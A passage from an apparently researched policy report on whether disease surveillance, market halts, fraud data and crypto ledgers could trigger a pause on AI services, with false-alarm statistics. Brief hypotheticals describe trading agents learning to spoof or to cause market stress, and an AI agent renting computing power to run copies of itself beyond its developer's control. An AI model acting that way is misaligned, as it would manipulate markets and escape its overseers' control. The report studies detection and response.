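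CASPER's fastest time from sample to warning is seven days, according to the same update. Staff took a sample on 9 March 2026, and a local health agency heard about the measles in it on 16 March. SecureBio thinks it can reach five days, and eventually three with heavy investment. Human review had become a bottleneck as the volume of data grew, and the group says that having AI models review the data first cut the human work by about 80 percent.

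A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. One person in the field interviewed for the Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) said the technology was "out in front of public health's resources and expertise". A health director who receives a list of odd sequences with no advice on what they mean may well wait for sick patients to appear before acting.

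### Travellers and aircraft

A new pathogen that emerges abroad may arrive by plane, so the CDC collects nasal swabs from volunteers at airports and wastewater from aircraft. Friedman, Morfino and Ernst report that this programme identified two subvariants during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 in late 2021, six weeks before anyone reported them globally.

In *New preprint* (McLaren, 2026), SecureBio and its partners describe early tests on composite samples of aircraft wastewater. Human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads than in city sewage, so less sequencing is needed to find one.

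*A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring* (Reddy, Tsui and colleagues, 2026) simulates a virus like SARS-CoV-2 arriving in England and Wales. In the simulation, sampling the wastewater of a quarter to a half of incoming aircraft detected the virus 22 to 26 days earlier than testing intensive-care patients, when there were 22 to 43 times fewer cases. However, testing in intensive care is a slow method to compare against, because patients arrive there late in an illness. According to the paper, false detections remain a risk, but a second test would reduce it substantially.

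IFP, a US think tank, proposes swabbing travellers at 20 US airports for $44 million and testing aircraft wastewater at six for $10 million. Its simulations suggest that swabs would detect a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015 percent of air travellers were infected, and aircraft wastewater before 0.04 percent. IFP assumes that laboratories can turn swabs into data within 24 hours and wastewater within 48, far faster than CASPER's seven days from sample to warning. The present programme is also much smaller, with the CDC testing aircraft wastewater at only four airports, according to CBS News.

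Traveller sampling helps most if the outbreak starts somewhere else. If someone released a pathogen in Chicago, it could spread among residents for weeks before enough infected people turned up on sampled flights.

### BioWatch

The US Department of Homeland Security runs BioWatch, a system started in 2003 to detect a deliberate release, with air samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas. Staff collect the filters and take them to laboratories, which test them by PCR for a short list of pathogens. The process takes about 12 to 36 hours. BioWatch can give warning before anyone falls ill, but only if the pathogen is on the list and travels through the air past a sampler.

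BioWatch has a poor record on false alarms. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements Until System Capabilities Are Established* (2015). Between 2003 and 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 positive results, about one a month, and none came from an attack. Officials attributed them to naturally occurring organisms, so the tests had usually detected real genetic material. The GAO also found that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information on how well BioWatch could detect an attack.

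At that rate, a rule that paused AI services after every such result would pause them about once a month. Local officials seem to have learned to treat a positive result as a reason to investigate, which makes sense but adds to the delay.

Newer air sampling combines filters with sequencing. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (Gratalo, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compared air samples with wastewater, clinical and national data. Air in a busy terminal contains what passengers breathe out, so sampling it could detect an outbreak that is already spreading, whereas BioWatch is designed to detect the release itself.

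### How far an outbreak grows during the delay

If infections double every *d* days, an outbreak that starts with *N* infections reaches a threshold *T* after

days to reach the threshold = *d* × log₂(*T* / *N*)

If an outbreak starts with 100 infections in a city of 10 million and doubles every three days, it reaches 10,000 infections, or 0.1 percent of the city, in about 20 days. Each week of laboratory delay after that multiplies the number of infections by 2^(7/3), or about five. The next table varies the doubling time and the threshold. All of its inputs are assumptions, including the starting number of infections, the size of the city, and steady growth with no immunity or change in behaviour to slow it.

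| Doubling time | Days to 0.01% (1,000) | Days to 0.1% (10,000) | Days to 1% (100,000) | Growth per week of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 7 | 13 | 20 | 11-fold |
| 3 days | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5-fold |
| 5 days | 17 | 33 | 50 | 2.6-fold |
| 7 days | 23 | 47 | 70 | 2-fold |

Suppose a sequencing system detects a virus at 0.1 percent and takes seven days to report it. If infections double every three days, the sample that contains the evidence is taken on day 20 and the warning arrives on day 27, when about 50,000 people have caught the virus. Cutting the laboratory time to three days reduces that number to about 20,000. Detecting the virus at 0.01 percent, with the same seven-day delay, reduces it to about 5,000 but makes sequencing much more expensive. If staff take only one sample a week, the warning could arrive up to a week later.

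The emergency-department trigger described earlier fires at about 46,000 infections, also around day 27. Under these assumptions, sequencing would give almost no head start over counting patients with coughs. Its head start would be much larger for a disease whose symptoms take longer to appear. If people went to hospital 12 days after infection instead of five, emergency departments would detect the outbreak a week later, at more than 200,000 infections, while sequencing would still detect it around day 27.

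A deliberate release might begin with more than 100 infections. Starting from 1,000 would make every date in the three-day row ten days earlier. The same number of people would have caught the virus when it crossed the threshold, but health officials would have less time to prepare.

### Programmes and funding in late 2026

Much of the US wastewater surveillance system was built with emergency COVID-19 funding. According to Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.*, the federal government put more than $500 million into it between 2021 and 2024, and that funding was due to run out on 30 September 2025. They estimate that such a system could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19.

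The Trump administration proposed cutting the National Wastewater Surveillance System's budget from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (Water Online, 2026) reports that the system appears to have avoided a cut that deep after the president signed a spending act on 3 February 2026. The administration has again requested large health cuts for fiscal 2027, but *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again* (Faust, 2026) expects Congress to reject them, as it did before. At the start of December, days after the country lost its measles elimination status, a bipartisan group in Congress was backing a bill to strengthen wastewater monitoring, according to *U.S. measles outbreak prompts bipartisan call for more wastewater testing* (The Sumter Item, 2026).

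A warning system needs staff as well as money. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* reports that the CDC's overall budget stayed at about $9.1 billion in fiscal 2026, but that by May its workforce had shrunk by about 28 percent since late 2024. Fewer staff could slow confirmation even if samples keep arriving on time.

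The CDC has also changed how it classifies wastewater readings. Truthout's critical article *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections* (2026) says that the agency raised its threshold for "high" COVID-19 activity by more than 75 percent between 2024 and 2026 without announcing the changes in advance. By the article's count, at least 37 states would have been in a higher category in late November under the 2024 thresholds. The CDC has given technical reasons for the revisions. Even if those reasons are sound, the revisions would have made a pause trigger based on the CDC's "high" category harder to set off without anyone amending the trigger. Such a trigger should therefore specify the measurement and a numerical threshold.

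The US administration has requested money for Biothreat Radar, a programme to detect unknown pathogens. IFP wants the programme to centre on metagenomic sequencing, at up to $100 million a year. In September 2026, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) announced a much smaller sum, £3 million over two years, for an England-wide programme called PRISM. It will test sewage from selected hospitals and busy places such as transport hubs for known and unknown pathogens.

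International coverage is patchier. *A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot* describes six months of sampling at one airport in each country, which its authors believe was the first transatlantic study of its kind. The pilot showed that such cooperation is feasible, but a global network would need far more than two airports.

### Natural, accidental or deliberate?

An alert from any of these systems shows that a pathogen is present or that more people are ill than usual, but not how the outbreak began. Patients have the same symptoms whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker.

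Investigators have taken a long time to tell deliberate or accidental outbreaks from natural ones. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately caused an outbreak of food poisoning that made 751 people ill. Health officials initially suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned the real cause about a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers and police searched the site. In 1979, an accidental leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not establish what had happened until the 1990s. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

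Whether an AI system helped a perpetrator is a further question, and none of these monitoring systems collects any evidence on it.

### Genetic tests for engineering

Genetic analysis can sometimes show that a person altered a pathogen. One way is to look for sequencing reads in which a stretch of a known virus runs directly into genetic material that does not belong there. SecureBio tested its software for this by adding harmless engineered viral particles to raw sewage. The software flagged 79 to 89 percent as many reads as a perfect method would have, across three engineered genomes. In computer simulations with a wider range of viruses, the figure was 71 percent.

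These figures measure how well the software recognises a telltale read once the sequencer has produced one. The chance of catching an engineered outbreak also depends on how many people are infected and how deeply the laboratory sequences its samples. Only some reads from an altered virus cross the altered part, so a system that relies on those reads needs more infections or more sequencing to detect the virus than one that can use every read from it.

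Even when software correctly identifies a sequence as engineered, the source may be harmless. In early use, SecureBio's software flagged three engineered sequences, all derived from HIV. The group identified one as a common lentiviral vector, a modified virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and thought laboratory contamination was the likely source. Vaccine strains can also appear in samples when there is no outbreak. When SecureBio found mumps in sewage downstream of an international airport, the sequence exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, suggesting that a recently vaccinated traveller had passed through.

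A negative result says just as little about intent, because an attacker could release a pathogen that nobody had altered.

Other researchers try to identify who designed a piece of engineered DNA. Software can learn a laboratory's design habits, such as reusing favourite parts. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook et al., 2022) describes a public competition to name the laboratory behind engineered plasmids, small rings of DNA that researchers commonly share. The best entries named the right laboratory more than 80 percent of the time and had it among their top ten guesses about 95 percent of the time.

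Those scores would probably fall in a real investigation. The competition used plasmids from a public repository, and the entrants had earlier examples from the laboratories they were trying to identify. Investigators would have no such examples from a secret laboratory, and a virus recovered from a patient is a different kind of sample from a plasmid. A list of the ten most likely laboratories would still give them places to start.

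Even a strong genetic match may not settle a case. After someone posted letters containing anthrax to US politicians and news organisations in 2001, the FBI spent years tracing the anthrax and named a suspect in 2008. In 2011, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish its source.

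## What can unusual financial flows show, and how fast?

An exchange can halt trading within seconds of a strange price movement, but the public may not learn about an unusual pattern of bank payments until more than a year after it began. Cryptocurrency transfers appear on public ledgers almost at once, though without names. Trading, bank and cryptocurrency records show orders and transfers, but rarely whether a person or an AI system decided to make them.

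| Signal | Who watches | What looks abnormal | How soon it shows | What AI activity might appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices and orders | Exchanges and market regulators | A price outside a preset range, or large orders that traders place and cancel | Seconds | Trading errors, manipulation |
| Payments and fraud losses | Banks, police and financial-crime agencies | Transfers that don't fit the customer, or a rise in complaints | Days to months | Automated scams, cloned voices, forged documents |
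| Public cryptocurrency ledgers | Analytics firms, crypto exchanges, anyone else | A sudden large withdrawal, or money reaching a known criminal's address | Seconds to minutes | Theft from smart contracts, an AI agent buying computing power |

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Prices also fell sharply in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that tracks the shares of 500 large US companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

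Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash, and their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes the rule behind the halt. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if a price falls to a certain level, so one fall can set off another. The software stops trading when such a chain would push the price outside a preset range. For the E-mini, the range was six points either way, or about 0.6 percent at that day's low. The rule uses only prices and waiting orders, so nobody had to know who was selling or why.

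When trading resumed, the price was 1056.75. It rose to 1097 over the next three minutes, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange.

Finding the cause took much longer. On the day itself, the SEC announced only that regulators were reviewing "unusual trading activity" (SEC, 2010). Twelve days later, the preliminary report found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism but could not completely rule them out. The final report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is dated 30 September, almost five months after the crash. It describes an automated program that sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, before the halt (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). The New York Times, quoted in the same article, reported that the cause was a single firm's attempt to hedge its investments, not market manipulation.

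That explanation turned out to be incomplete. In April 2015, US authorities unsealed charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. CFTC (2015) alleged that his software had kept large sell orders in the market for more than two hours before the crash. He had placed them intending to cancel them, a form of manipulation called spoofing. The CFTC alleged that close to $200 million of downward pressure from his orders contributed to the crash, but did not claim that he caused it alone. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and admitted the CFTC's allegations, according to CFTC (2016). Soon after the crash, CME had reviewed an hour of trading, including more than 3 million system messages, and found no evidence of improper activity.

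### Why the exchange could act without knowing the cause

The immediate problem on 6 May was a shortage of buyers. A short halt gives buyers time to arrive, so the same remedy applied whether the sellers were hedging, cheating or making a mistake.

The halt also lasted only five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during that time, but trades could not be completed (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011), so a needless halt would have done very little harm. The software had halted the E-mini several times before, including during the 2008 financial crisis. It stopped trading only in the contract whose price was collapsing, so any harm from the halt fell mostly on the people it protected.

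A pause on AI services would meet these conditions less easily. It would probably last days, and it would interrupt many customers who had nothing to do with the harm. It would also act on a tool that criminals might be using, rather than where the harm occurs, so it would not reduce the harm if they weren't using that tool.

Even in 2010, the halt solved only part of the problem. A second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45, and the selling program ran until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. About 14 percent of US-listed securities fell much further than the broad market, and some traded at one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule for slowing trading in a falling share, but other exchanges could keep trading at full speed. Some people thought the rule made the falls worse by sending orders elsewhere, while others thought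 it helped.

In June 2010, the SEC approved a rule requiring all US exchanges to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). If only one AI company paused, its customers could switch to a competitor, just as traders can move to another exchange when only one halts trading.

### Monitoring AI in markets

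The selling program of 2010 followed people's instructions, but regulators now also have to consider AI systems that choose their own trades. A faulty trading agent might sell in a loop. Many agents built on the same model might sell at once, or an agent might learn to spoof because spoofing makes money. Prices and orders would show any of this within seconds. However, an exchange's records show which account placed an order, not whether a person, a simple program or an AI model chose it.

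Authorities have started to collect that information separately, mostly by asking firms how they use AI. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might take similar positions and so amplify a shock. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance. It suggested indicators such as how heavily firms depend on the same few AI suppliers. These would help a regulator judge how bad a failure could be, but would not reveal one as it happened.

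The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has opened a consultation on updates to its Financial Crime Guide that cover AI, according to AMLP Forum.

### Suspicious activity reports

Banks look for activity that doesn't fit the customer, such as an account that receives money from dozens of strangers and empties the same day. When a US bank suspects a crime, it files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. It generally has 30 days to file after detecting the activity, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If an AI agent began moving stolen money on 1 March and the bank noticed on 15 March, the report could arrive as late as 14 April, or 14 May if the bank could not identify a suspect.

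FinCEN also receives a great many suspicious activity reports. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million for the year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day, up about 2 percent from 4.7 million the year before. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a consultancy's summary of FinCEN data, gives only 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, up about 8 percent. The three-month difference in dates seems too small to explain the gap.

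Investigators use mandatory reports from financial firms more to examine people they already suspect than to discover new crimes. In fiscal 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one such report in almost 89 percent of the cases opened by IRS criminal investigators. Only about 12 percent of the agency's investigations began with one.

Analyses of trends in the reports take longer still. Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* covers a FinCEN study of transactions made in 2024. Banks filed the last of the underlying reports in July 2025, and FinCEN published the study that autumn. In August 2026, FinCEN published an analysis showing that reports linked to suspected human smuggling had fallen by 62 percent in 2025. FinCEN's staff could have seen such a large drop sooner, but the public learned of it more than seven months after the year ended.

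In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks about criminals who use deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) to get past identity checks, and asked them to mark related reports with a keyword. The number of reports with that keyword would be a rough measure of AI-assisted fraud against banks, but it would include only the fakes that bank staff recognised.

### Fraud losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the newest official figures on AI-assisted fraud. In 2025, the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, this was the first year the FBI counted such complaints separately, so there is no baseline yet.

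| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65bn | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05bn | $30m | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2.13bn | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |
| All complaints, including other types | $20.88bn | $893m | 4.3% |

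The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" when the information in it refers to AI. This could overstate the problem, because a victim may wrongly assume that a chatbot wrote a polished message, or AI may have made no difference to the outcome. It could also understate the problem, because many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved, as the FBI notes. Understatement is probably the larger error, since someone fooled by a good voice clone has no reason to mention AI.

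Complaints about people posing as government officials rose 87 percent in a year, from 17,367 to 32,424, but only 260 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. We can't tell from these counts how much of the increase, if any, came from cloned voices. Ransomware victims filed 3,611 complaints, of which 16 mentioned AI, and those 16 reported no losses.

The Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, estimates that AI-enabled fraud reached $6.3 billion in 2025, far more than the FBI's figure of $893 million. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the group starts from the FBI's data and adjusts for unreported crimes. Its total for all online crime is about 7.1 times the FBI's, and so is its estimate for AI-enabled fraud. The group therefore seems to have applied the same multiplier to AI-related fraud as to other online crime, in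 which case its estimate adds no new evidence about how often criminals use AI.

Fraud data also arrive late because victims may not know they are being defrauded. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as targets of cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78 percent were unaware of the scam. Once people complain, the FBI could notice a surge within days, since it receives almost 3,000 complaints a day. But it published the 2025 totals in April 2026, up to 15 months after the crimes.

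Authorities can respond much faster to individual payments. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, an FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. In 2025, the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and got 58 percent of the money frozen. In one of those cases, home buyers had wired more than $449,000 after an email that seemed to come from their lawyers, and the full amount was still in the recipient's account. Like the halt in 2010, a freeze acts where the harm occurs, and the bank does not need to know whether AI wrote the email.

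### Cryptocurrency ledgers

Nearly three-quarters of the losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints involved cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a shared ledger that anyone can read. Each entry shows the amount, the time, and the sending and receiving addresses, which are strings of characters that people can create without giving a name.

Analysts can sometimes work out who controls a crypto address. They group addresses that seem to have the same owner, for instance because a single payment draws on several of them. They then follow the money until it reaches an exchange that has checked its customers' identities, and police can ask the exchange for a name. Thieves try to break the trail by swapping one currency for another or by using a mixing service, which pools many people's coins before paying them out.

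Tracing stolen funds to a culprit can be quick when the thieves are already known. On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit, and anyone could watch the coins move on the public ledger. Five days later, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea. Investigators had linked some of the addresses to earlier thefts. A new thief would have no such history, and even in the Bybit case the ledger could not show what tools the hackers had used.

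AI-assisted theft could plausibly appear in smart contracts, which are programs on a ledger that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. An attacker who finds a flaw in one can drain it without deceiving anyone. In December 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents attacked simulated copies of contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. The agents' attacks would have taken $4.6 million. On a real ledger, the withdrawals would be visible within minutes, but a human thief exploiting the same flaw would leave the same record. Some contracts let their operators pause withdrawals, which protects the money whether or not the thief used AI.

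The total amount stolen would be a poor trigger, because one theft the size of Bybit's can outweigh hundreds of small ones. A rise in the number of small thefts might be a better sign of automation, since AI could make it worthwhile to attack smart contracts that hold too little money to interest a skilled human.

An AI agent with access to cryptocurrency could also rent computing power, perhaps to run copies of itself beyond its developer's control. If analysts knew the cloud provider's payment address, they could see the payment arrive. But it would look like any other customer's payment unless they already suspected the sender. The provider holds the billing records that might tie the purchase to a particular agent.

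## How often would a threshold on these signals give a false alarm?

A government that watched 20 data series could expect about seven false alarms a year, even if each series gave a false alarm only once every 1,000 days. Surges caused by AI are presumably much rarer, so nearly every alarm would be false. Stricter rules increase the share of alarms that are real, but they also delay alarms or miss more of the real surges.

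### Baselines and single readings

To separate a surge from noise, software first estimates a baseline from past readings. It also estimates the standard deviation, which measures how far readings usually stray from the baseline. It then expresses each new reading as a departure:

*y* = (reading − baseline) / standard deviation

The simplest trigger fires when a single reading is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. If a country normally gets 100 ransomware reports a week, with a standard deviation of 10, the trigger fires above 130. If the noise follows a bell curve, chance alone causes a false alarm about once in 740 readings.

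The false-alarm rate depends a lot on which past readings go into the baseline. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* describes several baselines that public-health agencies use. One averages the previous seven days. Another also uses seven days but skips the two most recent, so that the first days of an outbreak don't inflate the baseline. A third method compares recent reports with totals from around the same time of year in each of the previous five years. This handles seasonal changes well, but it can mislead if reporting practices have changed over those years, as they have for software flaws.

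### The cumulative-sum rule

A single-reading trigger takes no account of earlier readings. Five weeks in a row at 115 reports would never set off the trigger at 130, although five such weeks together are very unlikely to be chance. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small departures:

*C*(new) = max(0, *C*(old) + *y* − *k*)

The alarm goes off when the sum, *C*, exceeds a threshold, *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* from every reading pulls the sum back towards zero when there is only ordinary noise. People usually set *k* to half the rise they want to catch, measured in standard deviations. The sum can't go below zero, because otherwise a long quiet spell would make it so negative that it hid a later rise.

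The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* tries the rule on 15 random numbers. The baseline is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, but from the eighth reading onwards the true average is about 56.5. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the sum develops like this:

| Reading | Value | Departure *y* | Sum *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
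| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fifth reading after the change. A trigger based on a single reading would not go off, because it needs a value above 65 and all 15 values are below 61.

### Speed against false alarms

A lower threshold catches a surge sooner but also fires more often on noise. The software company SAS publishes a table of how CUSUM performs on average. These are its figures for *k* = 0.5, when only a rise counts:

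| Threshold *h* | Readings between false alarms | Readings to catch a rise of one standard deviation | Readings to catch a rise of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 38 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 51 |

With daily readings and *h* = 5, the rule gives a false alarm about every two and a half years and takes about ten days to detect a rise of one standard deviation. With weekly readings, it gives a false alarm every 18 years but takes ten weeks to detect the same rise.

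For large thresholds there is a simple approximation, which Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give in their survey of the field:

average delay ≈ ln(readings between false alarms) / *D*

*D* measures how different the readings look after the change. For a rise of one standard deviation it equals one half, so making false alarms 2.7 times rarer adds about two readings of delay, as in the table. This is quite a good trade-off when the surge is large. For a faint change, *D* is tiny and the delay is long, a problem that *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also notes for market data. Xie and colleagues report that a slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms, but the proof assumes that readings are independent and that the analyst knows what they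 look like before and after the change.

*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2008) tested seven versions of the rule on real data, 14 years of case reports from Western Australia in which two epidemiologists had marked 15 outbreaks. With about one false alarm allowed every 200 days, the best version caught 60 percent of the outbreaks within a week. With about one allowed every 1,000 days, the best version caught only 27 percent that fast. Most versions still caught at least 80 percent of the outbreaks eventually at this stricter setting, but typically after a delay of weeks.

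Case counts also vary more than the textbook assumes, which causes extra false alarms. In July 2001, one reported case followed by four more triggered an alarm in every version, though the epidemiologists saw no outbreak.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a government watches 20 series, such as leak-site counts, emergency-department visits and fraud complaints, and each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. That is roughly the rate CUSUM gives on daily readings with *h* = 5.

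20 × 365 / 1,000 = 7.3 false alarms a year

Suppose also that AI causes a real surge once every five years and the system catches 80 percent of them. The system would then give 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 true alarms a year.

share of alarms that are real = 0.16 / (0.16 + 7.3) ≈ 2 percent

Over five years, officials would deal with about 37 false alarms and, on average, less than one real one. Nobody knows how often AI will cause a surge, but even if it caused two a year, only 18 percent of the alarms would be real. None of BioWatch's 149 positive results came from an attack, which is a worse record than either estimate.

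A government could raise the threshold, or it could act only when a second series confirms the first. The next table compares these options under further assumptions. The higher threshold gives each series one false alarm in 10,000 days but catches only 60 percent of real surges. Confirmation requires a partner series, chosen in advance for each series, to cross its own threshold within the next two weeks. The partner confirms 80 percent of the real surges that the first series catches.

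| Rule | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 7.3 | 0.16 | 2% |
| Higher threshold | 0.73 | 0.12 | 14% |
| Confirmation by an independent partner | 0.10 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Confirmation by a partner with shared causes | 2.2 | 0.13 | 6% |

An independent partner helps a great deal because it has only a 1.4 percent chance of firing by accident in any two weeks. Officials should choose the partner in advance, because if any of the other 19 series could serve as confirmation, at least one would fire by accident after almost a quarter of false alarms. Under that rule, only about one alarm in ten would be real, even if the system caught every real surge.

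The last row assumes that 30 percent of false alarms also trigger the paired signal, because the same event moves both series. Security firms' ransomware counts, for example, all draw on the same leak sites, so they amount to little more than one signal, and one large batch of postings, like Cl0p's, can make them jump together.

Series that look unrelated can also share causes. A security flaw in one popular product could raise decoy traffic, leak-site listings and financial losses in the same month. All three readings would be correct, but the alarm would be false if the trigger was meant to detect harm from AI. A second measure of damage helps rule out a data error, but it does little to rule out ordinary crime or an ordinary flu season.

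A false alarm rate of two percent may be acceptable if an alarm only starts an investigation. Watkins and colleagues make this point about disease data, where a false alarm does little harm if someone can review the figures quickly. The same rate is much harder to accept if every alarm pauses AI services that many people rely on.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried a trigger that required many conditions to be met at once. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, it launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money quickly to the poorest countries during an outbreak. Part of the money was to come from bonds and similar contracts, worth up to $425 million, that the Bank arranged in 2017. Investors in the riskier bonds earned interest 11.1 percentage points above a standard market rate, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World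 Bank's pandemic*, but they would lose their money if an outbreak met fixed conditions.

World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus. All of them had to hold:

- The outbreak had caused at least 250 cases.
- At least 250 people had died in the countries the Bank serves.
- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 percent of the cases.
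- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Cases in the countries the Bank serves were growing exponentially, as calculated by an independent firm, AIR Worldwide.

COVID-19 soon met most of these conditions. The growth condition was met last, according to the insurance news site Artemis. An earlier report from AIR had found that the bonds did not yet have to pay. Just before that report, bondholders disagreed about what the formula would show, according to Gulf Times, so even a fixed rule left room for argument about its result.

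| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | China reports the outbreak |
| 24 March 2020 | 12 weeks have passed, counting from that report |
| 31 March | Cases first meet the growth condition |
| 16 April | AIR's report confirms it |
| 27 April | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached them |

The outbreak met the growth condition 16 days before AIR confirmed it, a delay that was part of the design. AIR also needed data from the following week, and then had three days to report. When the outbreak met all the conditions, the poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases. By 24 April they had 35,195, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020).

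The best-known critic was Olga Jonas of the Harvard Global Health Institute, who had coordinated the Bank's work on pandemic influenza. She argued that the Bank had to make a payout unlikely to attract investors. She was already making her case in 2019, when an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed more than 1,800 people and the bonds had paid nothing. One Health Initiative's *Pandemic bonds* (2019) quotes her view that the Bank would do more good by paying for disease surveillance and basic health systems in poor countries.

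Mukesh Chawla, the Bank's adviser on pandemic financing, replied that the bonds were one part of a wider scheme to provide money between the start of an outbreak and the arrival of large-scale aid, MyJoyOnline reported. Euromoney's *Coronavirus* defended strict conditions as normal for insurance, which pays only if an event meets the terms. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* conceded that this bond was badly designed but argued that the general idea could still be sound.

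The defenders have a point about reliability. Investors had to give up the money once AIR had published its finding, and the countries received almost twice the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. But the critics were right about speed. The facility also had a smaller cash fund, controlled by a committee, which could send money within days of a decision. It paid out $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in Congo, while the automatic fund paid nothing. The Bank did not renew the bonds when they expired in July 2020.

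Negotiations over an AI trigger might go the same way. AI companies would lose revenue in a pause, so they would have a reason to ask for waiting periods and extra conditions. Each condition could sound sensible and still help delay the pause until most of the damage had happened.

### Tolerances on a change in harm

Some harms, such as psychological damage from chatbots, have no clear beginning or end, so a trigger based on their presence would fire permanently. For these "standing conditions", Gomez and colleagues propose the tolerances described earlier, which react only to abnormal changes.

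A reportable event could be a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a fixed period, or a reading that crosses a set level. A single-reading rule would catch a spike, and CUSUM suits a sustained increase.

Gomez and colleagues think reliable baselines are hard to establish because few incidents are recorded, and because AI companies hold most of the data on how people use their products and publish only occasional snapshots of it. The shortage of incidents matters because small counts vary more by chance, relative to their average. For example, if one category averages four recorded incidents a year and the incidents occur independently, chance alone produces eight or more in about one year out of 20, so a doubling would be weak evidence of a real increase. If the average were 400, chance alone would practically never produce a doubling.

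Ransomware and emergency-department counts are large enough for a baseline, but they don't record whether AI played a part. The FBI's count of fraud complaints that mention AI does, but it began only in 2025. No series covered so far has both a baseline and a record of AI's role yet.

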